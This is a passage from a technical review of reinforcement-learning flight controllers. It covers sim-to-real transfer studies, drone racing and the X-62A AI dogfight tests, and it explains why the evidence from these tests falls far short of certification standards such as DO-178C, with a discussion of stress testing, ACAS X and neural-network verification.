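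The researchers believe that 100 ms is far longer than the real delay and justify it as a safety margin. But in the 2021 wind-tunnel study, the total delay was more than ten times the delay in the electronics alone. The 10 ms estimate may also have left out mechanical delays, in which case 100 ms was closer to the real delay than the researchers thought.

They say delay and varied dynamics are crucial to the transfer. The evidence is stronger for delay, because they flew policies trained with short and long delays but report no similar flight comparison with and without varied dynamics.

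The learned controller and the ArduPlane PID controller ran on the same hardware and followed similar steps in roll and pitch, in an average wind of about 12.5 m/s, or 70 per cent of the aircraft's cruising speed. The learned controller reached new targets about as well as ArduPlane but held a persistent offset. Its commands were 2 per cent rougher in the roll test and 44 per cent rougher in the pitch test, although gusts may explain part of the difference. The aircraft was damaged after the PID flights, while the learned controller was not flying it, so the learned controller flew with a new wing and some duct tape. These repairs, if anything, put it at a disadvantage, and its performance suggests that the policy could tolerate a modest change in the aircraft.

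The aircraft still followed a path despite the persistent offset, because ArduPlane's guidance detected the resulting drift and adjusted its commands, as a pilot would. In another flight, the researchers estimated the offset and eliminated it by correcting the target angles by that amount.

The policy trained for three minutes of simulated flight flew stably and followed its targets reasonably well, but could not keep up with the most aggressive manoeuvres. Standard training took about 13 minutes of simulated flight to reach its final performance. The comparison with ArduPlane used a different policy from the three-minute one, so it doesn't show that three minutes of training can match a conventional autopilot. Bøhn and colleagues suggest that short training may help a policy transfer to the real aircraft, because it has less time to adapt to the simulator's peculiarities, but they have not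 tested this.

### Transfer studies from 2025

Mandralis and colleagues trained a policy for a drone that lands on wheels. As it descends, the drone tilts its four propellers outwards until they become part of the wheels. Beyond a tilt of 60 degrees, the propellers can no longer support the drone's weight, so it has to finish the landing while losing lift.

The policy flew the real drone only after the researchers added the motors' slow response and a 20 ms delay (one simulation step) to training. They also varied the thrust by up to ±20 per cent, the motor time constant between 0.10 and 0.20 seconds, and the speed of the tilting mechanism. Without these variations, the policy didn't even transfer to another simulator.

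The researchers compared the learned policy with model predictive control, which uses a model of the drone to plan ahead and revises its plan 150 times a second. This controller worked on the real drone although its model included neither the delay nor the motors' response, so it depended much less on accurate modelling of timing than the learned policy did. In one representative landing with each, the learned policy reached a tilt of 65 degrees and touched down at 0.5 m/s, compared with 60 degrees and 1.0 m/s for the predictive controller. But the learned policy rolled from side to side more, which the researchers attribute to remaining errors in the delay and motor response.

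Agyei and colleagues used a far simpler simulator, based on little more than Newton's second law, with thrust and gravity as the only forces. They used it to train controllers to hold the height of a 27-gram quadrotor. The controllers then had to fly the real drone up to 0.5 metres, on to 1 metre and back to 0.5. All of them completed the test and settled at the right height.

The researchers measured the error multiplied by the time at which it occurred, so that errors that persist count more. They state that this measure rose by 35 to 60 per cent for all controllers on the real drone, but their own results vary more widely:

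| Controller | Simulation | Real drone | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classical | 37.1 | 53.4 | +44% |
| DDPG | 39.3 | 63.1 | +61% |
| TD3 | 33.9 | 50.1 | +48% |
| TD-MPC2 | 47.6 | 58.7 | +23% |
| PPO | 60.3 | 55.2 | −8% |

DDPG is the deep deterministic policy gradient algorithm, TD3 is a refinement of it, and TD-MPC2 is the successor to TD-MPC. The PPO controller did slightly better on the real drone than in simulation. It overshot its targets by up to 50 per cent in simulation but by only 24 per cent in reality, perhaps because air resistance slowed the real drone.

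The classical controller got worse by about as much as most of the learned ones, so this gap came more from the simple model than from reinforcement learning. All the controllers also used three to almost six times as much total control effort in reality as in simulation. This affects battery life, and an error score alone would not show it.

### The argument from simulator to aircraft

The case for trusting a policy trained with domain randomisation rests on three premises:

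1. The real aircraft lies within the range of simulated aircraft.
2. A policy that flies well across the range flies well at every point in it.
3. The dangerous situations occur in the simulator, so the policy has learned to deal with them.

If all three were true, the policy would fly the real aircraft safely.

It is hard to be sure that the real aircraft lies within the training range, because every parameter has to be inside its limits at once. If a simulator has 20 independent parameters and each range has a 95 per cent chance of containing the true value, the chance that all 20 ranges do is only 36 per cent. An effect the designers left out, such as friction in the wind-tunnel mounting, lies outside every range, however wide. Even so, the randomised controller coped with that friction, and all of Agyei and colleagues' controllers flew a drone that their simulator modelled very crudely.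 A policy can therefore work outside its training range, but the training gives no assurance that it will.

Training on a range of fixed values also doesn't cover values that change in flight. In Marquis and Farhood's training, a rudder or aileron could jam at its centre or at 25 or 50 per cent of its travel to either side, and it stayed there. In their flutter test, the jammed surface jumped between positions, holding each for 0.2 to 1 second and moving no more than 20 per cent of its full travel from a central value. Most of these positions were within the trained range, and the policies received the current position at every step.

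The standard network's worst error rose from 37 metres with a fixed rudder jam to 160 metres with rudder flutter, and the average of each flight's largest error rose from 12 to 79 metres. In the worst flight, the aircraft banked and pitched excessively and climbed by nearly 40 metres, but it returned to its path once the rudder worked again. For the two designs with a second network, the worst error rose only from about 22 metres to 27 and 30. The test was simulated, so a real aircraft could respond differently to such a failure, but it shows that a policy can handle each condition separately and still fail when the conditions follow one another quickly.

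Training a policy across a range of simulated aircraft does not guarantee that it will fly every aircraft in that range well. Training maximises an average, so it can favour a policy that crashes on rare flights, or one that crashes one simulated aircraft in 100 and flies the rest slightly better. If the real aircraft resembles the simulated aircraft it crashes, the policy may crash the real one on every flight.

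Uneven training may have had a similar effect on Marquis and Farhood's standard network. Aileron jams came up twice as often in training as rudder jams, because an aircraft has two ailerons and one rudder. The network's worst error with a fixed jam was about 21 metres for ailerons and 37 metres for the rudder, and the researchers suspect that the unequal training contributed to the difference. Rudder jams may also be harder to handle, since the other designs had larger average errors with them too.

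Designers can train a policy for the worst case instead of the average. Marquis and colleagues did something close to this when they used an adversary for errors in the aerodynamics. Worst-case training better protects the aircraft closest to the worst case, but it makes the policy more cautious on all the others.

The premise about dangerous situations is the weakest of the three, because designers often have good reasons to leave them out. Marquis and Farhood limited jams to half of a surface's travel, since a more extreme jam could leave the aircraft with too little control to follow its path in wind. Bøhn and colleagues mostly started their simulated flights in conditions where they expected their model to be accurate. Their agent could still reach more extreme states, where the simulator was less reliable.

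Mandralis and colleagues trained a policy with pushes of up to a fifth of one propeller's maximum thrust. In later simulations, it recovered almost perfectly from pushes of up to five or six times that maximum thrust, but stronger pushes made it land too hard or too far from its target. The planning controller did not recover this well in any range of pushes and often hit the ground too fast, but it coped better than the policy with the largest pushes. Tests with only moderate pushes would have favoured the learned policy without showing where it fails.

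Finding that limit in a simulator requires a model that is accurate near it. For a fixed-wing aircraft, this means measuring the forces in a stall or a spin. A wind tunnel can provide some of these measurements, but the rest have to come from flying the aircraft close to loss of control.

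## What flight tests of learned controllers have shown

A flight test of a learned controller can show that the policy transfers, performs well or is safe, but these claims need very different amounts of evidence. A policy transfers if it can control the real aircraft after training in a simulator, and one good flight may be enough to show that. To show that it performs well, testers must measure its performance and compare it with a baseline, such as a conventional controller or a human pilot flying the same task. Safety depends on rare events, so showing it takes many flights with the same software.

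Suppose the example aircraft holds its height for ten minutes on a calm morning, then follows its course more closely than ArduPlane in 20 paired flights. Its policy transfers and performs well. But if the policy crashes on average once in 200 flights, there is a 90 per cent chance that none of these 21 flights ends in a crash.

What a flight test shows also depends on whether the policy can change. A frozen policy is the same on every flight, so the results of all its flights can be combined. A policy that learns in flight keeps changing during a test, so the test mostly provides evidence about the learning procedure. Many teams retrain or edit a policy after each flight, so each new version starts with no flight record.

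### Racing drones

Drone races provide unusually good performance data because organisers time every run and human champions fly the same course. In June 2022, three champion pilots raced time trials in Zurich against a quadrotor flown by a reinforcement learning policy. According to *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing* (2023), the pilots had a week to practise, and the policy was faster than all of them. However, the policy had the advantages of almost perfect motion-capture tracking and a shorter reaction delay than a person's. The result is therefore strong evidence about control but provides little evidence about flying with onboard sensors.

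The drone Swift raced in 2022 using only its own camera and inertial sensors, and its developers published the results in 2023. Its reinforcement learning policy commanded total thrust and rotation rates, as a human pilot does. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) credits it with several wins over champion-level pilots and the fastest time on an indoor track, at peak speeds of around 22 m/s. The survey *Autonomous Drone Racing* (2023) describes the Zurich drones as significantly faster than the experts when the drones used motion capture, but claims only that they could win races without it.

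Bahnam and colleagues at Delft University of Technology built a drone with a single forward-looking camera. A small network trained with PPO turns the drone's estimated position and motion into commands for the four motors 500 times a second, with no conventional controller in between. In April 2025 the drone won a competition in Abu Dhabi whose rules banned any external positioning system. Its fastest run of two laps through 11 gates took 16.56 seconds, and it beat three human world champions in a knockout tournament.

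The knockout results reflect reliability as well as speed, because none of the drone's knockout races had two completed runs to compare. The drone finished its quarter-final in 17.18 seconds and its semi-final in 16.59, but its human opponents have no recorded time in either race, and neither side has one in the final. When the drone finished, it was clearly faster than the humans, whose fastest recorded time in the tournament was 19.14 seconds.

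Bahnam and colleagues trained several networks, and the faster ones were less robust. The most reliable network made 43 flights, of which five failed, a success rate of 88.4 per cent. The team attributes most of the mishaps to hardware or development problems. It is reasonable not to blame the network for these, but an aircraft operator would still have to count them as failures.

Simulation predicted the networks' completion times well but their crash rates rather poorly. Errors in estimating the drone's position from camera images contributed to the crashes that the simulator missed. Guido de Croon, one of the researchers, said in Live Science's *World's fastest AI-powered racing drone outflies the best human pilots* that training used a simplified physics simulator without images, because the control network receives only the estimated state. Leaving out images makes training fast, but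 a low crash rate in simulation then covers only part of the system that flies.

The controller coped well with differences between simulated and real physics. On the fastest run, the measured forces and motor speeds sometimes differed from the drone's nominal model by more than 30 per cent, but the drone still finished. Bahnam and colleagues credit domain randomisation, which varied most physical parameters by 40 per cent or more in training.

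A human pilot won the next contest, held in Abu Dhabi in January 2026. MinChan Kim narrowly beat an AI drone in the deciding race of a best-of-nine final, according to an organisers' press release, ITWeb's *A2RL Drone Championship Sets the Pace for AI in Autonomous Flight* (2026). The fastest autonomous lap took 12.03 seconds, and the Delft team came second with 12.83. The 2025 times covered two laps, so they are not directly comparable. The release describes the winning software as "vision-based autonomy", so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning.

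### Fifteen flights with a simple model

Fixed-wing tests are closer to the example aircraft's task. In *Reinforcement Learning-Based Evolving Flight Controller for Fixed-Wing Uncrewed Aircraft*, Shukla, Benyamen and colleagues (2025) used the DDPG algorithm to train a controller to hold cruise speed and height, using a deliberately simple linear model of the aircraft as the simulator. Their 15 flight tests included changes of height and speed that the controller had not trained for.

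The controller transferred to the real aircraft and outperformed a well-tuned linear-quadratic regulator on several tasks. This is a little surprising, since the regulator is optimal for a linear model under its own quadratic cost. If both controllers were based on the same model, the learned one must have done better because it optimized a different objective or because it better handled differences between the model and the real aircraft.

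Shukla and colleagues then retrained the controller with data from its own flights. The retrained versions flew differently, and how well they flew depended heavily on the ratio of real flight data to simulated training. No one was on board to take over during the flights. Because several versions flew, the campaign provides less evidence about the safety of any one of them than the number 15 suggests.

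Loon, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, flew a learned controller for much longer. Its stratospheric balloons had to stay near a fixed point to provide internet access. A balloon has no engine and can steer only by changing height to find a wind that blows the right way. Bellemare, Candido and colleagues (2020) trained a policy for this in simulation, with a full reward for each step within 50 km of the target. Just outside that radius the reward drops to 0.4, and it halves with every further 100 km. This combines a band reward with a dense one, so the sudden drop strongly favors staying inside the radius, while the slope still rewards moving closer from 300 km away. In a 39-day test over the Pacific, the policy kept balloons within range more of the time than Loon's earlier controller did. That is good evidence of performance, although a balloon that drifts out of range endangers far fewer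 people than an aircraft that loses control.

### A jet controller that learned in flight

All of these controllers learned before take-off or between flights. In *Flight Testing Reinforcement Learning based Online Adaptive Flight Control Laws*, Konatala, Milz and colleagues (2024) tested one that learned during flight. They flew a Cessna Citation II, a twin-engined business jet that meets CS-25, the European certification standard for large aeroplanes. The controller started every trial with no aircraft model or previous training. As far as the researchers know, this was the first such test on an aircraft in this category.

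They call the method reinforcement learning, but it uses no neural network. The controller first learns how the aircraft responds, using a local linear model:

Δx(next) = F·Δx + G·Δδ

Here Δx is the latest change in the aircraft's state, such as its pitch rate and angle of attack, and Δδ is the change in the control surfaces' positions. The matrix F describes how a motion continues by itself, and G describes the effect of the controls. The software re-estimates both 1,000 times a second, giving recent measurements more weight.

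The controller then estimates the total cost still to come, xᵀPx, from the observed tracking errors and control deflections, and picks the control movement that minimizes it. The linear-quadratic regulator gets P from a model supplied in advance, whereas the Citation's controller had to learn F, G and P while flying.

At first the researchers ran the learning in stages. The elevator made a series of preset movements for about 20 seconds while the software learned F and G. The controller then trained for about 40 seconds, after which the researchers froze it and tested how well it followed commanded pitch or roll rates. In later trials, the controller kept learning throughout. Of the 21 trials, five failed:

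| Learning method | Pitch trials | Failures | Roll trials | Failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Learn in stages, then freeze | 7 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Keep learning | 3 | 0 | 8 | 0 |

Konatala and colleagues suggest some reasons why continuous learning might be better, but its better results may partly reflect the order of the trials. All 11 continuous trials came after the ten staged ones, when the team had already corrected several problems. Some of the trials they count as successes also had oscillations.

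In the two trials where pitch control failed, the software had estimated that a positive elevator deflection raises the nose, but in the Citation it lowers the nose. If the aircraft pitched up too slowly, the controller would deflect the elevator in the positive direction. The nose would drop, the error would grow, and the controller would tend to deflect the elevator further. In one of these trials the aircraft entered an abnormal flight condition. The controller could not correct the wrong estimate because the researchers had frozen F and G.

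Konatala and colleagues suspect that sensor noise and delays caused the wrong estimates, and they propose penalising any estimate with the wrong sign. Learning without a model makes a controller easier to move to another aircraft, but in this case it also left the controller without the correct sign, which an engineer could have supplied before take-off and which would have prevented the failure.

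The roll failures had a different cause. The Citation slowly rolls away from level flight if nobody corrects it, and in all three trials it did so before the controller had learned enough to stop it.

The safeguards limited what such failures could do:

- The controller moved only the surfaces for one axis at a time, and the others stayed at their settings for steady flight.
- A computer generated the commands, which kept the aircraft within a narrow range of speeds and inside an agreed block of airspace, at heights of 2,000 to 3,650 metres.
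- Pilots on board put the aircraft into steady flight before each trial, and engineers could disengage or reset the controller from a laptop.
- A second laptop compared the learned model's predictions with the measured motion, so the engineers could intervene if the model deteriorated.
- The team tested the model learning in flight before it let the controller train, and checked the trained controller before a full trial.

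None of these safeguards depends on the controller's cost function. They also do not establish how such a controller could operate without engineers watching its estimates.

The researchers also tested whether the controller could adapt. It learned to follow roll commands with the landing gear down, with the flaps at 15 degrees and with the flaps at 40 degrees, although it oscillated slightly in the last case. However, the pilots made each change before they engaged the controller, and between trials the team erased everything it had learned. The tests therefore show that it can learn four versions of the aircraft from scratch, but not that it can recover when a control surface jams in mid-flight, which is the emergency the researchers want it for. The controller also needs 20 seconds of test movements before it takes over, and a damaged aircraft may not stay level that long.

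### Dogfights in the X-62A

The best-known flights took place in the X-62A, the modified F-16 with safety trips. In December 2022, two programmes shared its first 12 flights with AI agents, as The Aviationist's *Artificial Intelligence Successfully Piloted The X-62 VISTA* (2023) reports. The agents in one programme practised long-range engagements, and those in the other, DARPA's Air Combat Evolution, practised close-range manoeuvring, both against simulated opponents. The agents controlled the aircraft for more than 17 hours, according to Lockheed Martin's *VISTA X-62 Advancing Autonomy and Changing the Face of Air Power* (2023).

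In September 2023, three years after the simulated AlphaDogfight contest, an agent flew the X-62A against an F-16 flown by a human pilot. The team began with defensive manoeuvres and built up to nose-to-nose passes. An officer quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024) said the aircraft came within 2,000 feet (about 610 metres) of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were just over a second apart.

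Official statements mostly describe the agents as "machine learning", but Shield AI, one of the contractors, states in *Autonomy for the World* that it trained its agents with reinforcement learning, among other techniques, in millions of simulated dogfights a day.

The agents transferred from simulation to flight, but they needed changes. Shield AI found that the simulation did not match flight exactly. In early flights its agent closed in too aggressively for a gunshot, so pilots suggested a rule tying closing speed to distance, which engineers added to the training. The programme's manager said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* that the original simulations had no rule against overloading the aircraft's structure. The team added one before the live dogfights. Without it, an agent could have learned to win simulated fights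 with manoeuvres that would break a real F-16.

There is almost no public evidence on performance. Officials declined to release the win-loss record, according to Breaking Defense's *In a 'world first,' DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet*. Shield AI expected its agents to win more than 90 per cent of offensive matches before they flew, but that was a condition for flying and doesn't show how they performed in the air.

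The safety record is better documented. Pilots on board could disengage the agent at any time, and Kohler (2024) reports in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* that they never had to during the dogfights. Shield AI says an engagement would stop if the aircraft broke certain limits, including a minimum altitude of 10,000 feet (about 3,000 metres) and a minimum separation of 1,000 feet (about 300 metres). According to a DARPA video cited by Breaking Defense, the aircraft never violated human norms for safe flight.

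### What 21 flights without a breach exclude

The Department of Defense counts 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, and no public account mentions a breach of the training rules in any of them. Suppose every flight has the same probability p of a breach and the flights are independent. The probability of 21 flights without a breach is then (1 − p)²¹:

| Breach rate per flight | Chance of 21 flights without a breach |
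| --- | --- |
| 1% | 81% |
| 5% | 34% |
| 10% | 11% |
| 13.3% | 5% |
| 20% | 1% |

To find the highest rate that is compatible with the record at 95 per cent confidence, set this probability to 0.05:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/21) = 0.133

The flights therefore rule out only breach rates above about 13 per cent. The true rate could be far lower, but an agent that broke a rule on one flight in 20 would have had about a one-in-three chance of completing the same flights without a breach. Ruling out rates above 1 per cent would take 299 flights without a breach, and certification requires failure rates far below that.

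The 13 per cent limit applies to the average breach rate over the 21 flights, and the latest version's rate could be higher because the software kept changing. The team made more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical changes over those flights, or nearly 5,000 per flight. Suppose the earlier versions never broke a rule, and the latest version flew once and would break one on half of its flights. There would still be a 50 per cent chance of all 21 flights passing without a breach. Most of the software probably stayed the same from one flight to the next, so the earlier flights are some evidence about the latest version, but nobody can work out how much from the number of changed lines.

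It is also unclear how many of the 21 flights included a real opponent. DefenseScoop's dates run up to the month of the dogfights, while Air & Space Forces Magazine puts all 21 flights before the dogfights. If the magazine is right, the calculation doesn't cover the dogfights. An agent can't come dangerously close to a simulated opponent, so flights without a real one provide no evidence about whether the agent keeps a safe distance.

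The team changed the agent frequently because it was looking for problems and fixing them quickly, with pilots ready to take over. This is a sensible way to develop an agent, but to measure how safe the agent was, the team would have had to stop changing it.

### Missile evasion, intercepts and other fighters

Several newer tests have put AI agents in control of fighters. The published accounts of these tests refer to "AI" or "various AI techniques" and do not name reinforcement learning:

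| Test | Task | Who could take over | Flights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X-62A, Have Remy, autumn 2025 | Evade simulated missiles | Two crew on board | About 6 |
| X-62A, Have Heat, April 2026 | Intercept a real aircraft | Safety pilots on board | 8 |
| VENOM F-16, announced July 2026 | Fly a converted standard F-16 | Pilot on board, with a switch | Not published |
| Gripen E, reported November 2026 | Long-range air combat | Not stated | Not published |

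Have Remy mainly tested how well agents transferred from simulation to flight. Aerospace America reports that engineers trained dozens of agents in simplified, randomised simulations and that at least five flew. The crew took over whenever an agent had evaded the missile, been hit or exceeded a safety limit. Participants said they were not judging the agents by how many missiles they evaded, since some scenarios were impossible to survive. Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) claims "robust sim-to-real transfer" over more than 100 test points, but neither account reports how often an agent exceeded a safety limit.

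One agent surprised its crew by banking right and pushing to turn left, where a pilot would normally bank left and pull. This made the crew float in their seats as the aircraft swung outwards into a dive, and the test engineer on board remembered the flight as "extremely nauseating". The published accounts don't give the training objective, but one that only counted missiles evaded would score this turn as highly as a normal turn that evaded as many.

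In the Have Heat tests, an infrared sensor on the X-62A tracked a T-38 training jet and passed its measurements to the agent. Agents in earlier tests had received simulated information about their target. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 AI-controlled intercepts in the eight flights, but the company doesn't give the number of attempts, so the success rate can't be calculated. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* reports that, in a parallel project, the Air Force tested improved safety rules that keep an autonomous aircraft within limits set by its users.

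Saab flew its own agents on the Gripen E, an operational fighter rather than a special test aircraft. Halldale Group's *AI Agent Flies Fighter in Combat Trials* describes agents that train for millions of simulated flight hours and learn as the system evaluates their actions against set objectives. This sounds very much like reinforcement learning, but the description would also fit other methods. The report establishes that an agent controlled the aircraft in long-range combat scenarios, but it gives no measure of how well the agent flew.

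The VENOM programme may eventually provide more safety evidence than any single test. Its kit lets a pilot switch an ordinary F-16 between human and AI control without changes to the jet's core software. There is only one X-62A, but DARPA (2026) describes a group of converted F-16s. Several aircraft flying the same frozen agent could together reach 299 flights in a reasonable time. However, DARPA says it plans to test multiple agents and develop them faster, which would again divide the flights among many versions.

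## Showing that a learned controller is safe enough to certify

It takes 299 flights without a breach to rule out breach rates above 1 per cent. The civil limit for failures that would destroy an airliner is about one in a billion flight hours, which is ten million times stricter if each flight lasts an hour.

European and American rules for large aeroplanes apply this limit to each *catastrophic failure condition*, meaning any failure or combination of failures that would normally destroy the aircraft and kill people on board. Regulators derived the number from accident records. Serious accidents used to happen about once in a million flight hours, and faults in aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators assumed 100 such failure conditions and divided that tenth among them, which gives each a limit of one in a billion flight hours.

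The rules allow less serious failures to happen more often. They also tie each class of failure to a *development assurance level*, which determines how rigorously engineers must develop the function. The glossary in The Air Current lists five levels, from A for functions whose failure could be catastrophic to E for those whose failure has no effect on safety.

| Worst effect of a failure | Highest rate allowed | Level | Failure-free hours needed to show it by testing |
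| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Catastrophic | 1 in 1 billion hours | A | 3 billion |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million hours | B | 30 million |
| Major | 1 in 100,000 hours | C | 300,000 |
| Minor | Higher rates allowed | D | Fewer |

An autopilot that could crash a large aircraft before the pilots could intervene would need level A. The small example aircraft doesn't have to meet these limits. In Europe, an operator may fly a drone under 25 kg with an uncertified autopilot if the drone stays within sight and below 120 metres.

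### Three billion hours without a failure

The hours in the table come from a simple calculation. If failures occur at a constant rate λ per hour, the probability of none in n hours is e^(−λn). Setting this to 0.05, as for the X-62A's 21 flights, gives the upper limit on the failure rate:

λ = ln(20) / n ≈ 3 / n

For a limit of one failure in a billion hours, n is three billion. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need 342 years to fly that many hours. A single failure in that time would raise the requirement to 4.7 billion hours, and retraining the policy would restart the count.

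A simulator can supply far more hours than flight tests. If it runs 27 times faster than real time, as Marquis and Farhood's training did by a rough estimate, 10,000 copies of it could fly three billion hours in about 15 months. But those hours would limit the failure rate only in the simulator. Suppose the simulator leaves out ice on the wings, which the real aircraft meets once in 100,000 hours, and the policy crashes in one of every 100 such encounters. These crashes alone would occur once in 10 million hours, which is 100 times the limit, however many hours the policy has flown in the simulator without crashing.

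Simulated hours can therefore support a narrower claim, about conditions that the simulator has been shown to reproduce. The policy tested in simulation has to be frozen and identical to the one that will fly, the simulator has to produce winds and faults as often as they really occur, and flight tests have to confirm the simulator's predictions. Any other conditions need separate evidence.

Certification of automatic landing already works this way. European rules allow an aircraft to touch down less than 60 metres past the runway threshold only about once in a million landings, and manufacturers can use simulated landings to show compliance if flight tests support the simulation. By the 3/n rule, showing this takes three million simulated landings without a short one. At one minute each and 27 times real time, one simulator could fly them in 11 weeks. A learned policy could go through the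 same test, which would be good evidence about where it touches down in ordinary wind and turbulence, but not about how it copes with a jammed rudder.

### Tracing requirements to code

The rules require a disciplined development process rather than a measured software failure rate, because nobody can test software for three billion hours. According to *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), the guideline ARP4754 determines how critical each aircraft function is and what failure probability is acceptable, and the requirements of the software standard, DO-178, follow from that.

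Under the current version, DO-178C, engineers break each requirement down into more detailed ones until they can link it to the code that fulfils it. They also trace every piece of code back to a requirement, to keep out functions nobody asked for. They then test the software against the requirements and check that the tests exercised all the code.

Suppose an autopilot must never command more than 45 degrees of bank. In a conventional autopilot, one line of code can enforce that limit, and a reviewer can find it. Marquis and Farhood's basic network consists of about 6,700 numbers, none of which is the bank limit.

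The designers could put the limit in the reward, say by subtracting a point for every step beyond 45 degrees. They could easily link the requirement to that term, but there would be no such link from the term to the network's weights, which also depend on the other reward terms, the discount factor, the simulator and the random seed. The penalty only lowers the reward when the aircraft exceeds the limit, so even a complete trace from the requirement to the reward formula would not show that the policy meets the requirement.

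Testing has a related problem. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises all of a network's units to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100 per cent coverage. Engineers therefore can't use gaps in coverage to detect incomplete tests, as they do with ordinary software.

A frozen network on suitable hardware can give the same output for the same input every time, as The Air Current notes, and Bøhn and colleagues switched off their policy's randomness for flight. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) also objects that engineers can't verify a network with repeatable tests because its output is non-deterministic by design, but this doesn't apply to most autopilots. Verification is still difficult because a repeatable output for one input reveals little about the outputs for other inputs.

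According to *Bounding the Black Box*, no commercial aircraft crash on record has resulted from a failure of software certified under DO-178. That claim depends partly on what counts as a software failure. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, software followed its requirements when it repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor. Checking code against its requirements doesn't reveal whether the requirements are wrong. A misspecified reward is a similar mistake, and tracing code to requirements more thoroughly wouldn't remove it.

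### Searching for rare failures

Random simulation spends nearly all its time on uneventful flights. *Adaptive stress testing*, developed for the collision-avoidance system ACAS X, uses reinforcement learning to search for failures. The autopilot flies with its weights frozen while a second agent chooses the gusts and sensor errors. At each step, this agent receives the log probability of the disturbance it chose, plus a large bonus if the aircraft crashes. Adding log probabilities is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the agent maximizes its total reward by finding the most probable sequence of disturbances that ends in a crash.

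If gusts follow a normal distribution and are independent from step to step, the agent's penalty for a gust of k standard deviations is k²/2. One gust of three standard deviations carries a penalty of 4.5, and so do nine successive gusts of one standard deviation. The nine gusts give the aircraft three times as much total push, so the search favours long runs of moderate gusts, which a test engineer looking for extreme weather might not try.

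A crash found this way tells the designers what to fix, but not how often the aircraft will crash, because many less probable sequences may also end in crashes. To estimate the rate, engineers can simulate flights with deliberately bad disturbances and correct for the bias:

P(crash) ≈ average over flights of [ crash · p(x) / q(x) ]

Here "crash" is 1 if the flight crashed and 0 otherwise, p(x) is the real probability of the disturbances x, and q(x) is their probability in the biased simulation. If one simulated flight in ten crashes, and the disturbances in each crash are 100 million times less probable in reality than in the simulation, the estimated crash probability is one in a billion. A few thousand simulated flights may be enough for such an estimate.

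However, the estimate is only as accurate as p(x), and nobody has measured how often one-in-a-billion gust sequences occur. The estimate also leaves out any type of crash that the biased simulation never produced, so an engineer can't tell from a low estimate whether the policy is safe or the search missed something.

### ACAS X as a precedent

ACAS X, which tells a pilot how to avoid another aircraft, is the nearest precedent for certifying behaviour that a computer derived from a cost function. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) describes two versions. ACAS Xa gives commands to climb or descend and should replace the current system, TCAS II, which often alerts pilots unnecessarily. ACAS Xu is for uncrewed aircraft and adds commands to turn.

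The designers described an encounter between two aircraft as a Markov decision process. They gave a near mid-air collision a large cost and an alert a small one, and they assumed probabilities for how both aircraft would move. Suppose a collision costs 1 and an alert costs 0.01:

| Collision risk without an alert | Collision risk with an alert | Expected cost without an alert | Expected cost with an alert | Best choice |
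| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3% | 0.5% | 0.030 | 0.015 | Alert |
| 0.8% | 0.1% | 0.008 | 0.011 | No alert |

*Dynamic programming* makes this comparison for every state, working backwards in one-second steps from the moment the aircraft are closest. At each step, it uses the Bellman equation, which also underlies reinforcement learning, to calculate the value of each choice from the values already calculated. This produces a table with a value for every advisory in every state, and the system issues the advisory with the best value.

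As the second row shows, the cost function allows some collisions to avoid unnecessary alerts. The designers relied on testing, not the cost function, for evidence of safety. They ran the lookup table through very large numbers of simulated encounters based on radar recordings, measured how often collisions and alerts occurred, and adjusted the costs when the results were unsatisfactory. Engineers could also check what the system would do in any state and plot the regions where it would command a climb.

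The designers of a learned autopilot can also use separate measures. They can treat the reward as a design tool, then freeze the policy and judge it by how often it crashes, strays or exceeds its limits. ACAS X also shows that a system can reach published industry standards even though no engineer wrote its decisions by hand.

The table itself is much harder to copy. Dynamic programming finds the best choice for the given costs, model and grid of states, whereas PPO finds an approximation that changes with the random seed. A table is also practical only with few variables. An aircraft has 12 or more, and with 20 values for each, the table would have at least 4 quadrillion states, before adding gusts or delays. ACAS X chooses from a short list of advisories and issues them only in rare encounters. The example autopilot chooses four continuous commands 25 times a second for the whole flight,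 so it has far more chances to make a wrong choice.

### Proving what a network will do

Even ACAS X became too large for its hardware. Christensen and colleagues put the raw output of dynamic programming at hundreds of gigabytes, and a table for ACAS Xu that is about 180 times smaller still exceeds 2 gigabytes. A current flight management computer has 512 megabytes of memory. Researchers therefore trained small neural networks to reproduce the table, which raised the question of whether the networks would always match it.

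Verification is meant to answer such questions for every input in a region, including untested ones. For the example aircraft, a typical property to verify would be that the policy always commands a roll to the left when the aircraft is banked more than 45 degrees to the right.

*Reluplex*, published in 2017, was the first solver of its kind built for deep neural networks. It handles networks of ReLU units, each of which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Once every unit is fixed as on or off, the network is a linear function, and standard methods can check whether any input in the region breaks the property. A network with 128 units has up to 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) on-off patterns. Reluplex avoids checking most of them by fixing a unit's state only when the answer depends on it, but in the worst case its running time still grows exponentially with the size of the network.

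Its developers used it to check ten properties of early ACAS Xu networks. Christensen and colleagues consider it practical only for small networks and limited regions of the input. Newer methods calculate outer bounds on a network's output, which is faster but may not settle whether a property holds. Christensen and colleagues cite a comparison of several methods for collision avoidance, which found that none was both complete and able to handle large problems.

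A proof about single commands also doesn't cover a whole flight. To show that the example aircraft stays above its height floor, engineers would have to calculate every state it could reach after one step, then every state it could reach from those, and so on for the 1,500 steps of a one-minute approach. They have to make each set slightly too wide to be sure it leaves out no reachable state. If this adds 1 per cent to the width at each step, the set is 12 times its true width after ten seconds, and it soon includes crashes that could never happen. The calculation also relies on a model of the aircraft, so any errors in the model carry over into the proof.

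### A network with a list of its mistakes

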